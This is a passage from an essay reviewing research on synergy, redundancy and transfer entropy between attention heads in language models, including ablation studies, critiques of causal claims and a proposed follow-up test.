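With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, the three versions did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that this training encourages memorisation, and that a model can store memorised facts anywhere. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The training experiments also measure something different from ablation, because a head that is useful to train is not necessarily one the model already depends on.

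### A more favourable reading

Riedl and Rosas are more confident. They call the synergistic core "causally necessary" for capabilities that require a model to integrate information. They also see the result as part of a wider pattern in which synergy increases as networks learn more varied tasks, and tasks that require a network to combine inputs depend on synergistic neurons. For this pattern they cite *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, by Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024). Rosas is an author of all three papers, so this is not independent support.

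The ablations show that the models depend heavily on the selected heads as a group, but not that synergy between the heads causes this dependence. The heads are also at similar depths and may lack duplicates, either of which could explain the result.

Riedl and Rosas's guidelines are stricter than their reading of the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out explanations such as autocorrelation, test a second measure of redundancy, and use interventions before making causal claims. They also warn that synergy in recorded activity is not the same as synergy under intervention. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used interventions but don't report the other two checks.

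### Synergy measured by ablation

Ablating heads in pairs is one way to test whether they work together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does this for ten GPT-2 heads involved in the name-completion task described earlier. The strongest synergy, 0.383 against a redundancy of 0.003, was between heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the wrong name. Three heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in pairs. These values would be a good test of persistent synergy, because pairs that score high on it in recordings should also interact strongly under ablation. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

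*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) offers some support for the idea that early layers are redundant. It reports a negative interaction in every group of three attention heads it examined in the first layer of several language models, and interprets this as redundancy. But in one set of results, the pairwise values were nearly all 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, so they may only reflect the size of the dataset, as with the 12 bits in the deterministic networks of Goldfeld and colleagues. The analysis also does not show whether middle layers differ.

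Recent work with language models estimates TE, but not between the models' modules. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) estimates TE between people in an online discussion. The paper blocks a language model's attention to one person's earlier posts and measures how much worse the model predicts another person's next post.

The recordings by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues would be enough for a first direct test. Adding the right four parts gives the TE between any two heads and the AIS of each head, with one step of history. A researcher could rank the heads within each layer by AIS, by total outgoing TE and by persistent synergy, and repeat the ablations with each ranking. If AIS predicted the damage as well as persistent synergy did, the synergy scores might only measure how long each head's own activity lasts.
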